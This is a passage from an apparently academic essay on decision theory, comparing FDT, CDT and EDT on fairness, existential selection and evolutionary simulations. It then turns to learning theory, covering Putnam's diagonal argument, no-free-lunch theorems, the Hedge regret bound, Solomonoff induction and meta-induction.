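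In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe almost the same problem. Someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT or EDT agent might win. Yudkowsky and Soares find this intuitively unfair to the FDT agent, and suggest comparing her result with that of a CDT agent in a game built around a copy of the CDT agent. On that comparison, FDT and EDT agents get $1,000 in the boxes built for their own theories, which is the most that any theory allows, and a CDT agent may get less. But Yudkowsky and Soares say it is unclear how to find the matching problem in general, or whether there always is one.

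Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that "depends only on her behaviour" has no neutral meaning. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT, and evidential theorists will say this is the right standard. Causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

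The work in provability logic defines a problem as fair if one can prove that any two agents who take the same act get the same outcome. This definition is neutral between decision theories, since it doesn't mention causes, evidence or algorithms. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition if the predictor runs the agent's program, but the evil problems are fair too. So on the most neutral definition available, no theory is best in every fair problem. A narrower definition might rescue the claim that some theory is, but it would have to exclude the organiser's boxes for some reason other than that X does badly with them, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't yet have such a definition.

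### No best theory, but better and worse ones

Some decision theories are still better than others. We can make any theory worse by changing its advice in a single fair problem, so that its followers accept $5 when they could have had $10. In every other fair problem, the original and changed theories recommend the same act, so their followers get the same outcome. The original is therefore better in one fair problem and no worse in the rest, even though neither is the best possible theory.

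Most real rivals among decision theories each do better than the others on some problems, so ranking them is harder. *How can we compare decision theories?* draws a parallel with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A strategy that ever cooperates does worse than it could have against an opponent who always defects, and one that opens by defecting does worse than it could have against an opponent who cooperates until the first betrayal and never again. No strategy is best against every opponent, so the useful question is which opponents one is likely to meet.

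The post suggests judging decision theories the same way, by the problems people are likely to face. One commenter wanted the theory that does best under the true distribution of future events. Another answered that there is no true distribution, because probabilities describe what someone knows and change as they learn more. If so, two people with different expectations could reasonably rank the same theories differently.

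There is also little reason to expect anyone to act as the organiser. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it unrealistic to ask for a theory that earns the most in every circumstance. They consider it a much more serious complaint that a theory's followers volunteer to lose money, as CDT agents do in the two-box sale. The seller in that sale makes a profit, but no player loses money to the organiser, who has to supply the money in the boxes. She couldn't recover it with an entrance fee, because a follower of X who expects to leave with $1,000 won't pay more than that to play.

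People do meet opponents who profit by guessing what they will do, such as a thief trying to guess a safe's combination. The thief resembles the organiser with ten boxes, but he gains only if he is right about this particular owner. If she picked the combination at random, knowing which decision theory she follows won't help him open the safe.

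## Agents whose existence depends on how they decide

A follower of X who faces the organiser's boxes risks only money. Other choices affect whether an agent survives, or whether anyone creates it at all. These cases suggest an objection to the claim that every procedure eventually breaks. Any agent that exists to make a decision must have decided well enough to get there, so existence seems to select for procedures that work.

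In some cases, agents come to exist, or continue to exist, only if their way of deciding allows it. We can call this filtering existential selection. The term has no settled use, but the idea goes back at least to *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a forum post that readers were discussing in February 2011.

The objection needs three premises: that how agents decide affects whether they exist, that procedures that break tend to remove the agents that use them, and that a procedure that has kept its user in existence so far is likely to keep doing so.

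Most of the failures described so far aren't fatal, which weakens the argument. A CDT agent in the two-box sale loses 25 cents on average and can make the same losing choice again the next day. Agents also die through bad luck, when no rival procedure would have saved them. So an agent's existence shows only that its procedure hasn't yet failed fatally, though it may have failed in smaller ways many times.

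### Prometheus

*You're in Newcomb's Box* describes two boxes that each contain $100. You may take both boxes or only box B. Before you choose, you learn that a god called Prometheus looked through a large set of blueprints for human embryos and created only those he expected to take just box B in this situation. His predictions were very good, though not perfect.

CDT and EDT agents take both boxes. Someone facing the choice already knows that she exists, so her choice neither affects that fact nor gives her new evidence about it, and taking both boxes gets her $200 instead of $100.

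The comparison changes if we judge policies from before Prometheus made his selection. Let p be the probability that he predicts correctly, let v be the value of existing in dollars, and count never existing as 0:

EU(take one) = p × (v + 100)

EU(take both) = (1 − p) × (v + 200)

If p is 0.99 and v is $1,000,000, taking one box is worth $990,099 and taking both is worth $10,002. If Prometheus is right more than two-thirds of the time, taking one box is the better policy even for someone who puts no value on existing, because people he never creates collect no money.

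An FDT agent who leaves $1,000 behind in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem has the same reason to take one box here. UDT's recommendation depends on which possible worlds count. If they include worlds where Prometheus rejected the agent's blueprint, UDT recommends taking one box. If they include only worlds where someone faces the choice, it recommends taking both, since everyone who faces the choice gets $200 that way.

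One argument for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is that a CDT agent who hears about the predictor early enough would bind herself to take one box. This argument doesn't carry over to the Prometheus case, because Prometheus has finished choosing by the time the agent exists, so she gains nothing by binding herself. She could still have something to gain if Prometheus predicts by running detailed simulations and she thinks she might be one of them.

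One reader of the post argued for taking both boxes on the grounds that "once I exist I know I exist". The post's author replied that the same reasoning would lead people to take both boxes in any transparent version of Newcomb's problem. That is true, but only people who already reject taking both boxes in those versions will see it as an objection.

Another reader changed the options to a horrible self-mutilation or a million dollars, with Prometheus creating only people he expected to choose the mutilation. This reader would take the money because, even if 10,000 people chose mutilation for every one like him, he already knew he wasn't one of them. The policy calculation can also favour refusing the mutilation. An agent need not value existence above everything else, and if life after the mutilation would be worse than never existing, refusing is the better policy.

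The Prometheus case also shows that a person's existence is little evidence that their decision procedure works. If the blueprints were evenly split between one-boxers and two-boxers and Prometheus was right 99 per cent of the time, 99 in 100 of the people he created would take one box, and each of those one-boxers would give up $100. A god who liked people to take both boxes would have created mostly two-boxers instead, and no procedure would lead every possible creator to create the people who use it.

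### Azathoth and the smoking lesion

The post then replaces Prometheus with natural selection, which it calls Azathoth, after a mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. People exist because their ancestors had children. The post argues that if Prometheus's selection is a reason to take one box, then natural selection is a reason to have as many children as possible, and even to cheat or murder when that would spread one's genes. The author didn't want to believe this and asked readers to refute it.

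The most useful reply was that the Azathoth problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion. Some genes make people more likely to put other things ahead of having children, and people with those genes are less likely to have come into existence. Choosing not to have children is then a symptom of such genes, just as smoking is a symptom of the lesion. Azathoth is therefore no problem for a theory that recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case, as FDT does.

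A critic answered that the genes might shape a person's whole decision process, not just an urge she can notice and override. If deciding means setting the output of that process wherever it runs, a person who decides against children is supposing that her ancestors decided against them too. Another reader pointed out that her ancestors did have children, whatever she decides. But a defender of FDT can't rely on that, because FDT agents ignore known facts of this kind when they leave money in a transparent box.

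The defender can say instead that the ancestors weren't running the same algorithm on the same input, because they had different beliefs and almost none of them had heard of any bargain with natural selection. One reader described a planet where the argument might work. Conditions there stay almost exactly the same for an immense number of generations, and no message can pass from one age to another. A creature on that planet, unlike people on Earth, could reasonably think that its ancestors had faced the same choice with the same information.

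The post argues, correctly, that a predictor doesn't have to model anyone. It could find the past player most like you and fill the box according to what that player did. If you and that player choose alike 95 per cent of the time, this works as well as a 95 per cent accurate predictor. But it needs a close match between the two choices, which natural selection doesn't provide here. Genes that encourage sex, for example, may spread without having any particular effect on whether their carriers use contraception.

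### The procreation case

Schwarz closes this gap by stipulation in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In the example, an agent is deciding whether to have a child, and she knows that having one would make her miserable. She has reason to think that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. She would much rather be miserable than not exist.

Suppose a life without children is worth 100 to her, a life with them 20, and never existing 0. Let q be the probability that she would not exist if FDT recommended against having children. An FDT agent calculates:

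EU(have a child) = 20

EU(don't) = (1 − q) × 100

She has the child if q is above 0.8. If a miserable life were worth 60, q would only need to exceed 0.4. A CDT agent with the same father has no child and a life worth 100. Schwarz adds that the FDT agent's own reasoning slightly supports her belief about her father, since he did decide to have a child.

The case challenges the defence of FDT as the theory an engineer would choose. If an engineer changed how this one agent decides, the agent's father would still have done the same thing. But an FDT agent supposes a different output for FDT in general, so she treats her father's decision as depending on hers, even though her own disposition had no part in it.

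In *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1*, the blogger Heighn calls the problem unfair, because only FDT agents have a father who decided as they do. Heighn's corrected version, Procreation\*, gives every agent a father who followed the same theory as the agent. In this version FDT agents have children and CDT agents don't, so only FDT agents exist, and Heighn concludes that FDT wins. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* takes the opposing view that being rational needn't make people better off in a world rigged against rational people.

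The charge of unfairness is harder to defend than it looks. Schwarz's father resembles the organiser, because the child's existence depends on what FDT recommends, whichever theory the child follows, just as the organiser's boxes depend on what X permits, whoever is choosing. Anyone who exists in that family and decides against children gets 100. Nobody has a well-motivated principle that excludes this case, and one that did would probably exclude the organiser's boxes too.

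Procreation\* has a different drawback. If fathers and children always choose alike, no CDT agent ever faces the problem, so FDT can win only if we count people who never existed as losers. Schwarz prefers to judge a theory by how an agent does in the problem she actually faces, and on that test there is no CDT agent to compare the FDT agent with.

Over several generations, selection favours FDT because FDT agents have children, even though each of them would have been happier following CDT. A line of FDT agents could continue indefinitely with every one of them miserable, while a CDT agent who appeared in that line would have a good life and no descendants.

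The philosopher William MacAskill's Bomb case raises a similar disagreement about which agents count. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free, but it holds a bomb if a predictor expected her to take the right one. The predictor tells her in a note that the bomb is there. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions, and an FDT agent takes the left box and dies. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* replies that this happens to only one FDT agent in a trillion trillion, while nearly all the others save $100. A death that rare would have almost no effect on natural selection, but the agent who has read the note knows that she will die if she takes the left box.

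### Surviving 300 periods

After an agent comes into existence, it has to keep surviving. Suppose that 1,000 agents each apply some procedure without revising it, and that an agent dies if its procedure breaks. If every procedure has a 1 per cent risk of breaking in each period, we should expect about 49 agents (0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent) to be left after 300 periods. These agents have perfect records, but each still faces a 1 per cent risk in the next period. Every procedure was equally likely to break, so they survived by luck, and their survival isn't evidence that their procedures were better.

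Now suppose that 500 of the agents face a risk of 0.1 per cent per period and the other 500 face 2 per cent:

Safer kind: 500 × 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 370 survivors

Riskier kind: 500 × 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 1 survivor

About 99.7 per cent of the survivors are the safer kind, and the average risk has fallen from 1.05 per cent to about 0.11 per cent. So the existential-selection argument works in this case, and an agent that has lasted this long probably has one of the better procedures.

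It works only while situations keep coming from the same source, though, because the risk of breaking depends on the surroundings as well as the procedure. If conditions changed so that the two kinds swapped risks, selection would have left the survivors with an average risk of 1.99 per cent, almost twice that of the original unfiltered group.

The average risk fell because the riskier agents died early. This made the group look as if it were learning, but no agent's risk went down. The safer agents have a constant risk, so they also break eventually. Half of them are gone by about period 693, and after 10,000 periods only about one in 22,000 is left.

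An agent has a chance of lasting for ever only if its own risk shrinks fast enough. The earlier risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on (1/n² from n = 2) do, since the chance of surviving up to step N is (N + 1)/(2N), which approaches 1/2. Risks of 1/n from n = 2 shrink too slowly, since that chance is then 1/N, which approaches zero. In general, if no single risk is certain death, the chance of lasting for ever is above zero exactly when the risks add up to a finite total.

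| Risk of breaking | Chance of surviving 300 periods | Chance of never breaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every period | 4.9% | 0 |
| 0.1% every period | 74.1% | 0 |
| 1/n, from n = 2 | 0.3% | 0 |
| 1/n², from n = 2 | 50.2% | 50% |

The fact that an agent has lasted 300 periods is a poor guide to whether its risk of breaking is constant or shrinking. The procedure with a constant risk of 0.1 per cent per period is more likely to last that long than the one with a 50 per cent chance of never breaking. The objection therefore requires some reason, other than the agent's continued existence, to think that its risks are shrinking.

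### What evolution favours

Natural selection depends on how fast agents multiply as well as on how long they last. Brian Skyrms argued in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) that Jeffrey's version of EDT provides the right framework for evolution when individuals' strategies are correlated with those of the individuals they meet. The average payoff to a strategy a, which determines how fast it spreads, is:

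W(a) = Σ P(b | a) × payoff(a against b)

Here P(b | a) is the chance that an individual using a meets one using b. The formula has the same form as EDT's.

Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 10 and leaves the cooperator with 1. If r is a cooperator's probability of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's, and W is the average payoff, then W(cooperate) − W(defect) = 6r − 3, so cooperation spreads if r is above one half. If individuals meet at random, r is zero and defection spreads. The individuals don't have to reason about evidence or anything else, because the correlation might exist just because relatives live near each other. Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* considers how evolution sometimes supports rational choice and sometimes doesn't.

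In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated competition between decision theories. The first simulation had 10,000 agents playing the prisoner's dilemma just described. It began with equal numbers of unconditional cooperators, FDT agents, and defectors, who stood in for CDT agents. Before each game, each player received a signal of the other's type that was right 90 per cent of the time. FDT agents cooperated only if the signal identified another FDT agent. After every 100 rounds, the program copied 1 per cent of the agents, removed 1 per cent, and gave 0.1 per cent a random new type. High earners were more likely to be copied, and low earners were more likely to be removed.

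In the first generation, FDT agents averaged 6.8 points, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1, and FDT agents later took over the population. When signals were right 60 per cent of the time or less, FDT agents never found it worth cooperating, so they defected like the CDT agents and the two types spread at the same rate. At about 65 per cent, the signal was accurate enough for FDT to win eventually.

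Topper also started one population with a large majority of CDT agents. FDT agents still took over, and he concludes that CDT is vulnerable to invasion. But when he switched off the random changes of type, the ratio of CDT to FDT agents stayed at about nine to one. He reports that the FDT agents began cooperating only when the two groups were about equal in size. Until then both types were defecting, so selection could not favour either, and the random changes of type must have caused most of the rise in FDT agents up to that point.

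His second simulation used the transparent boxes, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a 99 per cent accurate predictor. FDT agents average 9,910 a round and CDT agents 1,100, and FDT won even when the population started with only CDT agents. When he chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs. If the predictor is too inaccurate, or the prizes are too close together, FDT agents also take both boxes and do no better than CDT agents.

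In a third game, players tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess. FDT settled at about 78 per cent of the population and CDT at 22 per cent. This is weaker evidence, because Topper built his CDT agents to ignore one another when estimating the average, which he grants makes them rather shallow.

These results show that a profitable policy can spread even if each act it recommends looks like a sacrifice. Whether FDT would spread depends on which competitors it faces, and the simulated contests were mainly between FDT and CDT. EDT agents who met a likely twin in the prisoner's dilemma could cooperate for much the same reason as FDT agents, though they would lose in the transparent boxes, as CDT agents do. The contests also left out impostors who give off the FDT signal and then defect. An impostor would earn 10 points from each FDT agent it fooled, so FDT's lead in the first game lasts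 only while the signal is hard to fake.

### Theories that selection can't tell apart

Natural selection acts on what agents do, and different theories combined with different values can produce the same behaviour. Schwarz uses this in *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why evolution needn't have favoured FDT, even if our ancestors often met blackmailers and prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose a CDT agent in a prisoner's dilemma cares about the other player's points as much as her own. Cooperating is then worth 14 to her if the other player cooperates and 11 if not, while defecting is worth 11 and 8, so she cooperates without considering what her algorithm outputs elsewhere. Defectors could easily exploit her unless she cared this way only about people who seemed likely to care about her in return.

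Human emotions may work this way. Someone who pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem may just hate breaking promises, and someone who takes revenge that harms them too may just be angry. An observer could describe both as following a good policy, but neither has to compare policies. CDT can recommend both acts to people with those feelings.

Evolution doesn't favour quite the same behaviour that FDT recommends, either. If two unrelated organisms decide in exactly the same way, an FDT agent treats their choices as one output. But when one organism makes a sacrifice for the other, a gene it carries is no more likely to spread unless the other organism carries a copy or returns the favour.

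Researchers have tried to prove more general results, called selection theorems, about the kind of agent that natural selection, market competition or the training of a machine will favour across a broad class of environments. The Kelly criterion, a rule for repeated betting, is a simple example. Suppose an agent can stake any share of its money at even odds, with a 60 per cent chance of winning each time. Staking everything on every bet maximises its expected money, but a single loss leaves it with nothing, and its chance of winning 300 bets in a row is about 3 in 10⁶⁷. An agent that stakes a fifth of its money each time typically has about 420 times its starting money after 300 bets. The agents left with money will be those that bet cautiously, as if they valued the logarithm of their wealth.

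If something removes agents who waste resources, the theorems about sure losses become selection theorems, which predict that the surviving agents will behave as if they were maximising expected utility. But many of these theorems assume that the agent has no memory or other internal state, and they require a resource, such as money, that the agent values only as a means. Humans do have memory and other internal states, which may be one reason they don't have tidy utility functions.

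Neither kind of theorem separates CDT from its rivals, because in ordinary betting an agent's choice of stake is no evidence of whether it will win. Any process of selection has the same limit. If two theories recommend the same act in every situation that a population meets, their followers have the same chance of surviving, whatever the theories would recommend elsewhere. For example, about 25 of 500 CDT agents and about 25 of 500 FDT agents will survive 300 periods without predictors if each agent has a 1 per cent risk of dying in each period. If someone then offered the survivors Newcomb's boxes, their identical records would not help predict which of them would win the million. The exception is when theories differ in how much effort they take to apply. Followers of a slower theory can do worse even where the verdicts agree, and selection will favour whichever theory reaches the same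 act with less effort.

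## The sequence that defeats any fixed learning rule

Natural selection can give a population better procedures without improving any agent in it. A learner can itself improve, because it uses the results of earlier rounds to decide what to do next, but this gives it only limited protection from traps set in advance. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that for any computable rule that predicts what comes next, there is a regular pattern that the rule never learns.

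### Putnam's diagonal argument

Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s appears one bit at a time, and a rule predicts each bit from the earlier ones. The rule is computable, meaning that a program can work out each prediction in a finite time. We can build a sequence that the rule gets wrong at every step by repeatedly running the rule on the bits so far and adding the opposite of the bit it predicts. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because Georg Cantor's original version changes the entries along the diagonal of an infinite table.

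Take a simple majority rule, which predicts whichever bit has been more common so far and predicts 0 when there is a tie. The first five steps are:

| Bits so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The majority rule is wrong every time, although the sequence simply alternates. Someone could patch the rule to predict further alternation whenever there are at least two bits and they have alternated from the start. The same construction then produces 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the patched rule gets all five bits wrong.

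If a rule gives probabilities instead of definite predictions, the construction picks as the next bit one to which the rule assigns a probability of one half or less. The rule therefore never assigns the correct bit a probability above one half, however long the sequence gets.

Since the rule is computable, the sequence built against it is too, so some other program predicts that sequence perfectly. In a passage quoted in Belot (2020), *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine". Any machine can be extended to learn one more sequence in addition to everything it already learns. The extended machine predicts the sequence that defeats the original until the data depart from it, then copies the original. But another sequence defeats the extended machine, just as another problem defeats a patched decision theory in Skalse's construction.

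Belot also shows that every rule fails on almost all infinite sequences. Here, a rule succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. From then on, the sequence matches the rule's predictions, so the rule and a finite opening determine the whole sequence. There are only countably many finite openings, so each rule succeeds on at most countably many of the uncountably many infinite sequences.

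Putnam's argument proves the weak claim for computable prediction rules, since each of them fails on some sequence. It doesn't show whether anyone would meet that sequence. An opponent with a copy of the rule could easily produce it. Without an opponent, the chance of meeting it depends on the rule. The majority rule could easily fail by accident, because many things alternate, but the sequence that defeats a more sophisticated rule may never occur in nature.

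### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s, are about averages over all possible problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who guesses on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two in another three, and three in the last. This is because, for any given rule, each history produces a different pattern of right and wrong guesses, and there are only eight patterns. So every rule is wrong half the time on average, including the rule of expecting the opposite of whatever has happened so far.

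The theorem for learning from examples works in the same way. Suppose there are m possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1. An algorithm A sees the correct labels for n of them, where n is less than m, and guesses the rest. Let error(A, f) be the share of unseen inputs that A gets wrong if f is the true labelling. There are 2ᵐ possible labellings, and for every algorithm A and every choice of the n inputs:

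(1/2ᵐ) × Σ error(A, f) = 1/2

The sum runs over every possible f. In Wolpert's more general version, the labels can be partly random, and averaging over all the probability distributions that might produce them gives the same result.

Many scientists choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means testing them on data they haven't seen and keeping the one that predicts best. Wolpert (2020) shows in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that keeping the worst one would work just as well, averaged over all problems.

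The average may not matter much, though, because it gives every labelling equal weight. That is the same as tossing a fair coin for each label, so the labels an algorithm has seen give no information about the others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe this as in effect assuming that learning is impossible. All algorithms do equally well on that assumption. AISafety.info, an educational website, points out that an algorithm only has to work in our universe, which has a lot of structure, and can do badly in universes without it.

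This reply has a precise version for algorithms that search for the best of many options. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all search algorithms perform equally over a finite set of equally likely problems only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which option has which value in any problem in the set always gives another problem in the set. Practical classes of problems are unlikely to be like this. For example, if you shuffled the altitudes on a map of the Alps, you wouldn't get a map of another mountain range.

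Wolpert argues that pointing out that some problems are more likely than others isn't enough to justify an algorithm, because the world's structure could be wrong for that algorithm. He doesn't claim that all problems are equally likely. An algorithm does well to the extent that it matches the problems it is used on, so anyone who relies on it is assuming a match. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has given no reason to start from the uniform average over all problems, so nobody has to refute it before preferring one algorithm to another.

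A weaker conclusion holds without the average. Any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. But many standard algorithms also take a model or set of hypotheses that the user chooses, and one can often prove that such an algorithm does as well as possible given that model.

### Randomising among listed options

The best reply to Putnam's construction also starts from a list of options that someone has chosen. Suppose a learner picks one of N options in each of T rounds. In every round, each option has a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner incurs the loss of the option it picked. The goal is to keep the learner's regret small, where regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single option on the list.

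The multiplicative-weights algorithm, also known as Hedge, does this as follows.

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. Pick an option at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Observe what every option lost in that round, including those you didn't pick.
4. Multiply each option's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η (eta) is a fixed learning rate.
5. Return to step 2.

As Neuteboom (2020), in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment*, reports, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed that if η = √(8 ln N / T), then on every sequence of losses:

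expected total loss − total loss of the best option ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, which starts at N. Each round multiplies the sum by at most e^(−η × expected loss + η²/8), by a standard inequality. The sum is always at least the weight of the best option, which ends at e^(−η × its total loss). Comparing these upper and lower bounds and taking logarithms shows that the regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The chosen η makes these two terms equal, and they add up to the regret bound.

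With 10,000 rounds and 10 options, the bound is √(5,000 × 2.303), or about 107. So the learner loses at most about 0.011 more per round, on average, than the best option, which is roughly 1 per cent of the largest possible loss. Over a million rounds, this falls to about 0.1 per cent. Adding options raises the bound slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of options. With 1,000 options instead of 10, the bound over 10,000 rounds rises from 107 to 186.

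An algorithm must randomise to guarantee low regret against an adversary. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, notes that an adversary can make any deterministic algorithm suffer the maximum loss in every round. The adversary predicts which option the algorithm will pick, gives that option a loss of 1, and gives the others 0. With ten options and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm loses 10,000. The ten options' losses also total 10,000, so at least one option lost no more than 1,000, and the regret is at least 9,000.

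The same adversary can know everything about Hedge except how its coin tosses will come out. If all ten weights are equal and she gives one option a loss of 1, the learner loses only 0.1 on average. But if she sees each toss before setting that round's losses, she can again make the learner lose 1 every round.

The majority rule in effect follows whichever of two options, "always predict 0" and "always predict 1", has the better record. On 10,000 alternating bits it makes 10,000 mistakes, while each of those options makes 5,000. Hedge with the same two options makes at most about 5,059 on average. Hedge still doesn't learn that the bits alternate, because neither option predicts alternation. If we add a third option that does, Hedge makes at most about 74 mistakes on average.

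This doesn't contradict Putnam, because the bound only rules out a listed option doing much better than Hedge. If Hedge's predictions are computable probabilities, someone can still build a sequence by always choosing the bit that Hedge is less likely to predict. Hedge will then be wrong at least half the time on average, while a program that isn't on its list gets every bit right.

This is also consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. On 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, every prediction rule, including Hedge, makes 5,000 mistakes on average. But the better of "always 0" and "always 1" makes only about 4,960 on average, because we choose between them after seeing which bit was more common. So any learner has an expected regret of about 40 on random bits. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on the general √(T ln N) rate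 for worst-case regret.

Hedge is a stable procedure because its rule for changing the weights never changes. Suppose that breaking a procedure means making it do substantially worse per round than a rival on a fixed list. Then no sequence chosen without seeing the tosses can be expected to break Hedge over a long run, so Hedge is a counterexample to this version of the pessimist's strong claim.

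### Trying to list every rule

Since a longer list adds so little loss, one could try to put every computable prediction rule on it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains how far this works. A predictor's loss on each bit is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that appeared, so certainty in the right bit gives a loss of 0 and a fifty-fifty forecast gives a loss of 1. The rules get starting weights that add up to at most 1, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Their forecasts are then averaged by weight, and the weights are updated as the bits come in. The total loss of the combined forecast never exceeds that of a rule with starting weight w by more than −log₂ w. With the weights above, the excess over the tenth rule is at most 10, however long the sequence runs.

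This seems to give a predictor that does nearly as well as any computable rule on every sequence, but Putnam's argument shows that the predictor can't be computable. If it were, we could build a computable sequence on which it lost at least 1 in every round, while a rule on its own list lost nothing. No program can make the list, because any program that lists all the rules that always give an answer also lists some that run for ever.

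The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a way around this in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. Their approach allows rules whose programs may never finish, as long as another program can approximate the rules' probabilities from below. A program can list all of these rules, and their weighted combination is itself a rule of this kind. That combination looks like the universal learner that Putnam ruled out.

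It fails at the last step, because predicting the next bit requires dividing the probability of the longer sequence by that of the shorter one, and a program can't approximate the result from below. A program can produce estimates that converge on the right answer, but nobody can tell how close they are at any stage. Sterkenburg shows that moving to still weaker kinds of computability doesn't help, because the diagonal argument applies again.

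In practice, someone would eventually have to stop the calculation and use the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable rule, and some sequence defeats it. Sterkenburg is also sceptical of treating Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal to approximate. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to some version of it, so aiming to approximate it doesn't help anyone choose which predictor to build.

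Putnam thought that scientists could escape this result because they propose theories. On his account, they use the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far, and if anyone ever proposes the true one, they will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, replies that a weighted combination of proposed hypotheses could do the same. If a program decides which hypotheses to propose and when, the whole method is computable, so some sequence defeats it. If people decide, the method works only when they think of the right hypothesis. I think this is a strong reply, since Putnam's scientists avoid the proof only because he hasn't fully specified their method.

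Putnam wanted probabilities for sentences that include arithmetic, because scientific theories use it, and this adds a further difficulty. In a well-known framework by Gaifman and Snir, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, point out that an arithmetical formula for these probabilities would pick out exactly the arithmetical truths, and Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula can. The probabilities are therefore very far from computable. The most natural weaker framework that Mercier and colleagues consider allows an arithmetical formula for the probabilities, but they still aren't computable.

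### Meta-induction

Regret bounds also bear on the much older problem of induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. David Hume argued that nobody can justify induction without assuming what they are trying to prove. Even the argument that induction has worked so far relies on it. In the twentieth century Hans Reichenbach answered that we need only show that induction succeeds if any method does, not that it will succeed. Sterkenburg notes that Reichenbach's own version of this argument, which used observed frequencies to predict future ones, ultimately didn't convince people.

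Gerhard Schurz revives the idea in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019) using regret bounds. He recommends meta-induction, which means applying induction to prediction methods and relying on each according to its record. The bounds are theorems that hold on every sequence, so they support this policy without assuming that the world is regular. Ordinary induction has so far had a better record than rivals such as clairvoyance, so a meta-inductivist has reason to use it now.

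Schurz also has an answer to the no-free-lunch theorems. A uniform distribution over all infinite bit sequences assigns probability 1 to those that no program can generate and in which 0s and 1s are equally common in the long run. Someone who adopts this distribution is therefore certain from the outset that the world is irregular, so the distribution is hardly neutral.

His argument avoids Hume's circle, because the bounds also cover worlds in which induction stops working. But it justifies less than most people want from induction. The bound limits how far the follower can fall behind the best method in total over many rounds, and guarantees nothing about the next round. With ten methods and 10,000 rounds, a follower could lose 100 more than the best method in the next hundred rounds and still be within the bound. So meta-induction is a sensible long-run policy, but the theorem doesn't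 show that the sun will probably rise tomorrow. Meta-induction is also optimal only among the methods available to the follower.

### What small regret leaves out

*Robust Online Learning* (2026) stresses that the guarantee holds for any set of options. That includes a bad set. If all ten options lose 1 in every round, the learner loses 10,000 over 10,000 rounds and has no regret. The bound doesn't show whether a much better option is missing from the list.

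The bound also allows early ruin. Suppose that one of ten options never loses and the other nine always lose 1. With the learning rate set for 10,000 rounds, an option keeps about 96 per cent of its weight after each loss of 1, so the learner should expect to lose about 17 of the first 20 rounds. Its expected total loss is about 54, well within the bound of 107. But a person who could survive only ten losses would almost certainly be ruined before the algorithm had learned much. A higher learning rate would help in this case but would weaken the guarantee on other sequences.

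Regret compares Hedge with the best single option, which may be a poor standard if conditions change. Suppose option A is perfect for 5,000 rounds and then loses every time, while option B does the reverse. Each loses 5,000 in total, and Hedge loses about as much because B only catches up with A at the end. Switching from A to B halfway would lose nothing. Neuteboom describes a remedy that runs copies of the algorithm starting at different times and treats the copies as options. It needs only 14 active copies in round 10,000 and can keep regret small over any long enough stretch of rounds.

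Finally, regret compares the learner's loss with what another option would have lost if the sequence had stayed the same. This can be misleading when the environment reacts to the learner. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma from Topper's simulations is repeated against an opponent who cooperates until the learner first defects, and then defects for ever. Once the learner has defected, her best option is to keep defecting, which earns her 4 a round. Her regret is low, because cooperating against the same defections would have earned only 1 a round. But she would have earned 7 a round if she had cooperated from the start.

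*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes a similar gap for forecasts that affect what they forecast. Under its definition, a forecaster can have low regret just by being accurate, without finding the forecast that would have scored best once its effects are included. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money and so prove perfectly accurate, even if a more optimistic forecast would also have come true.

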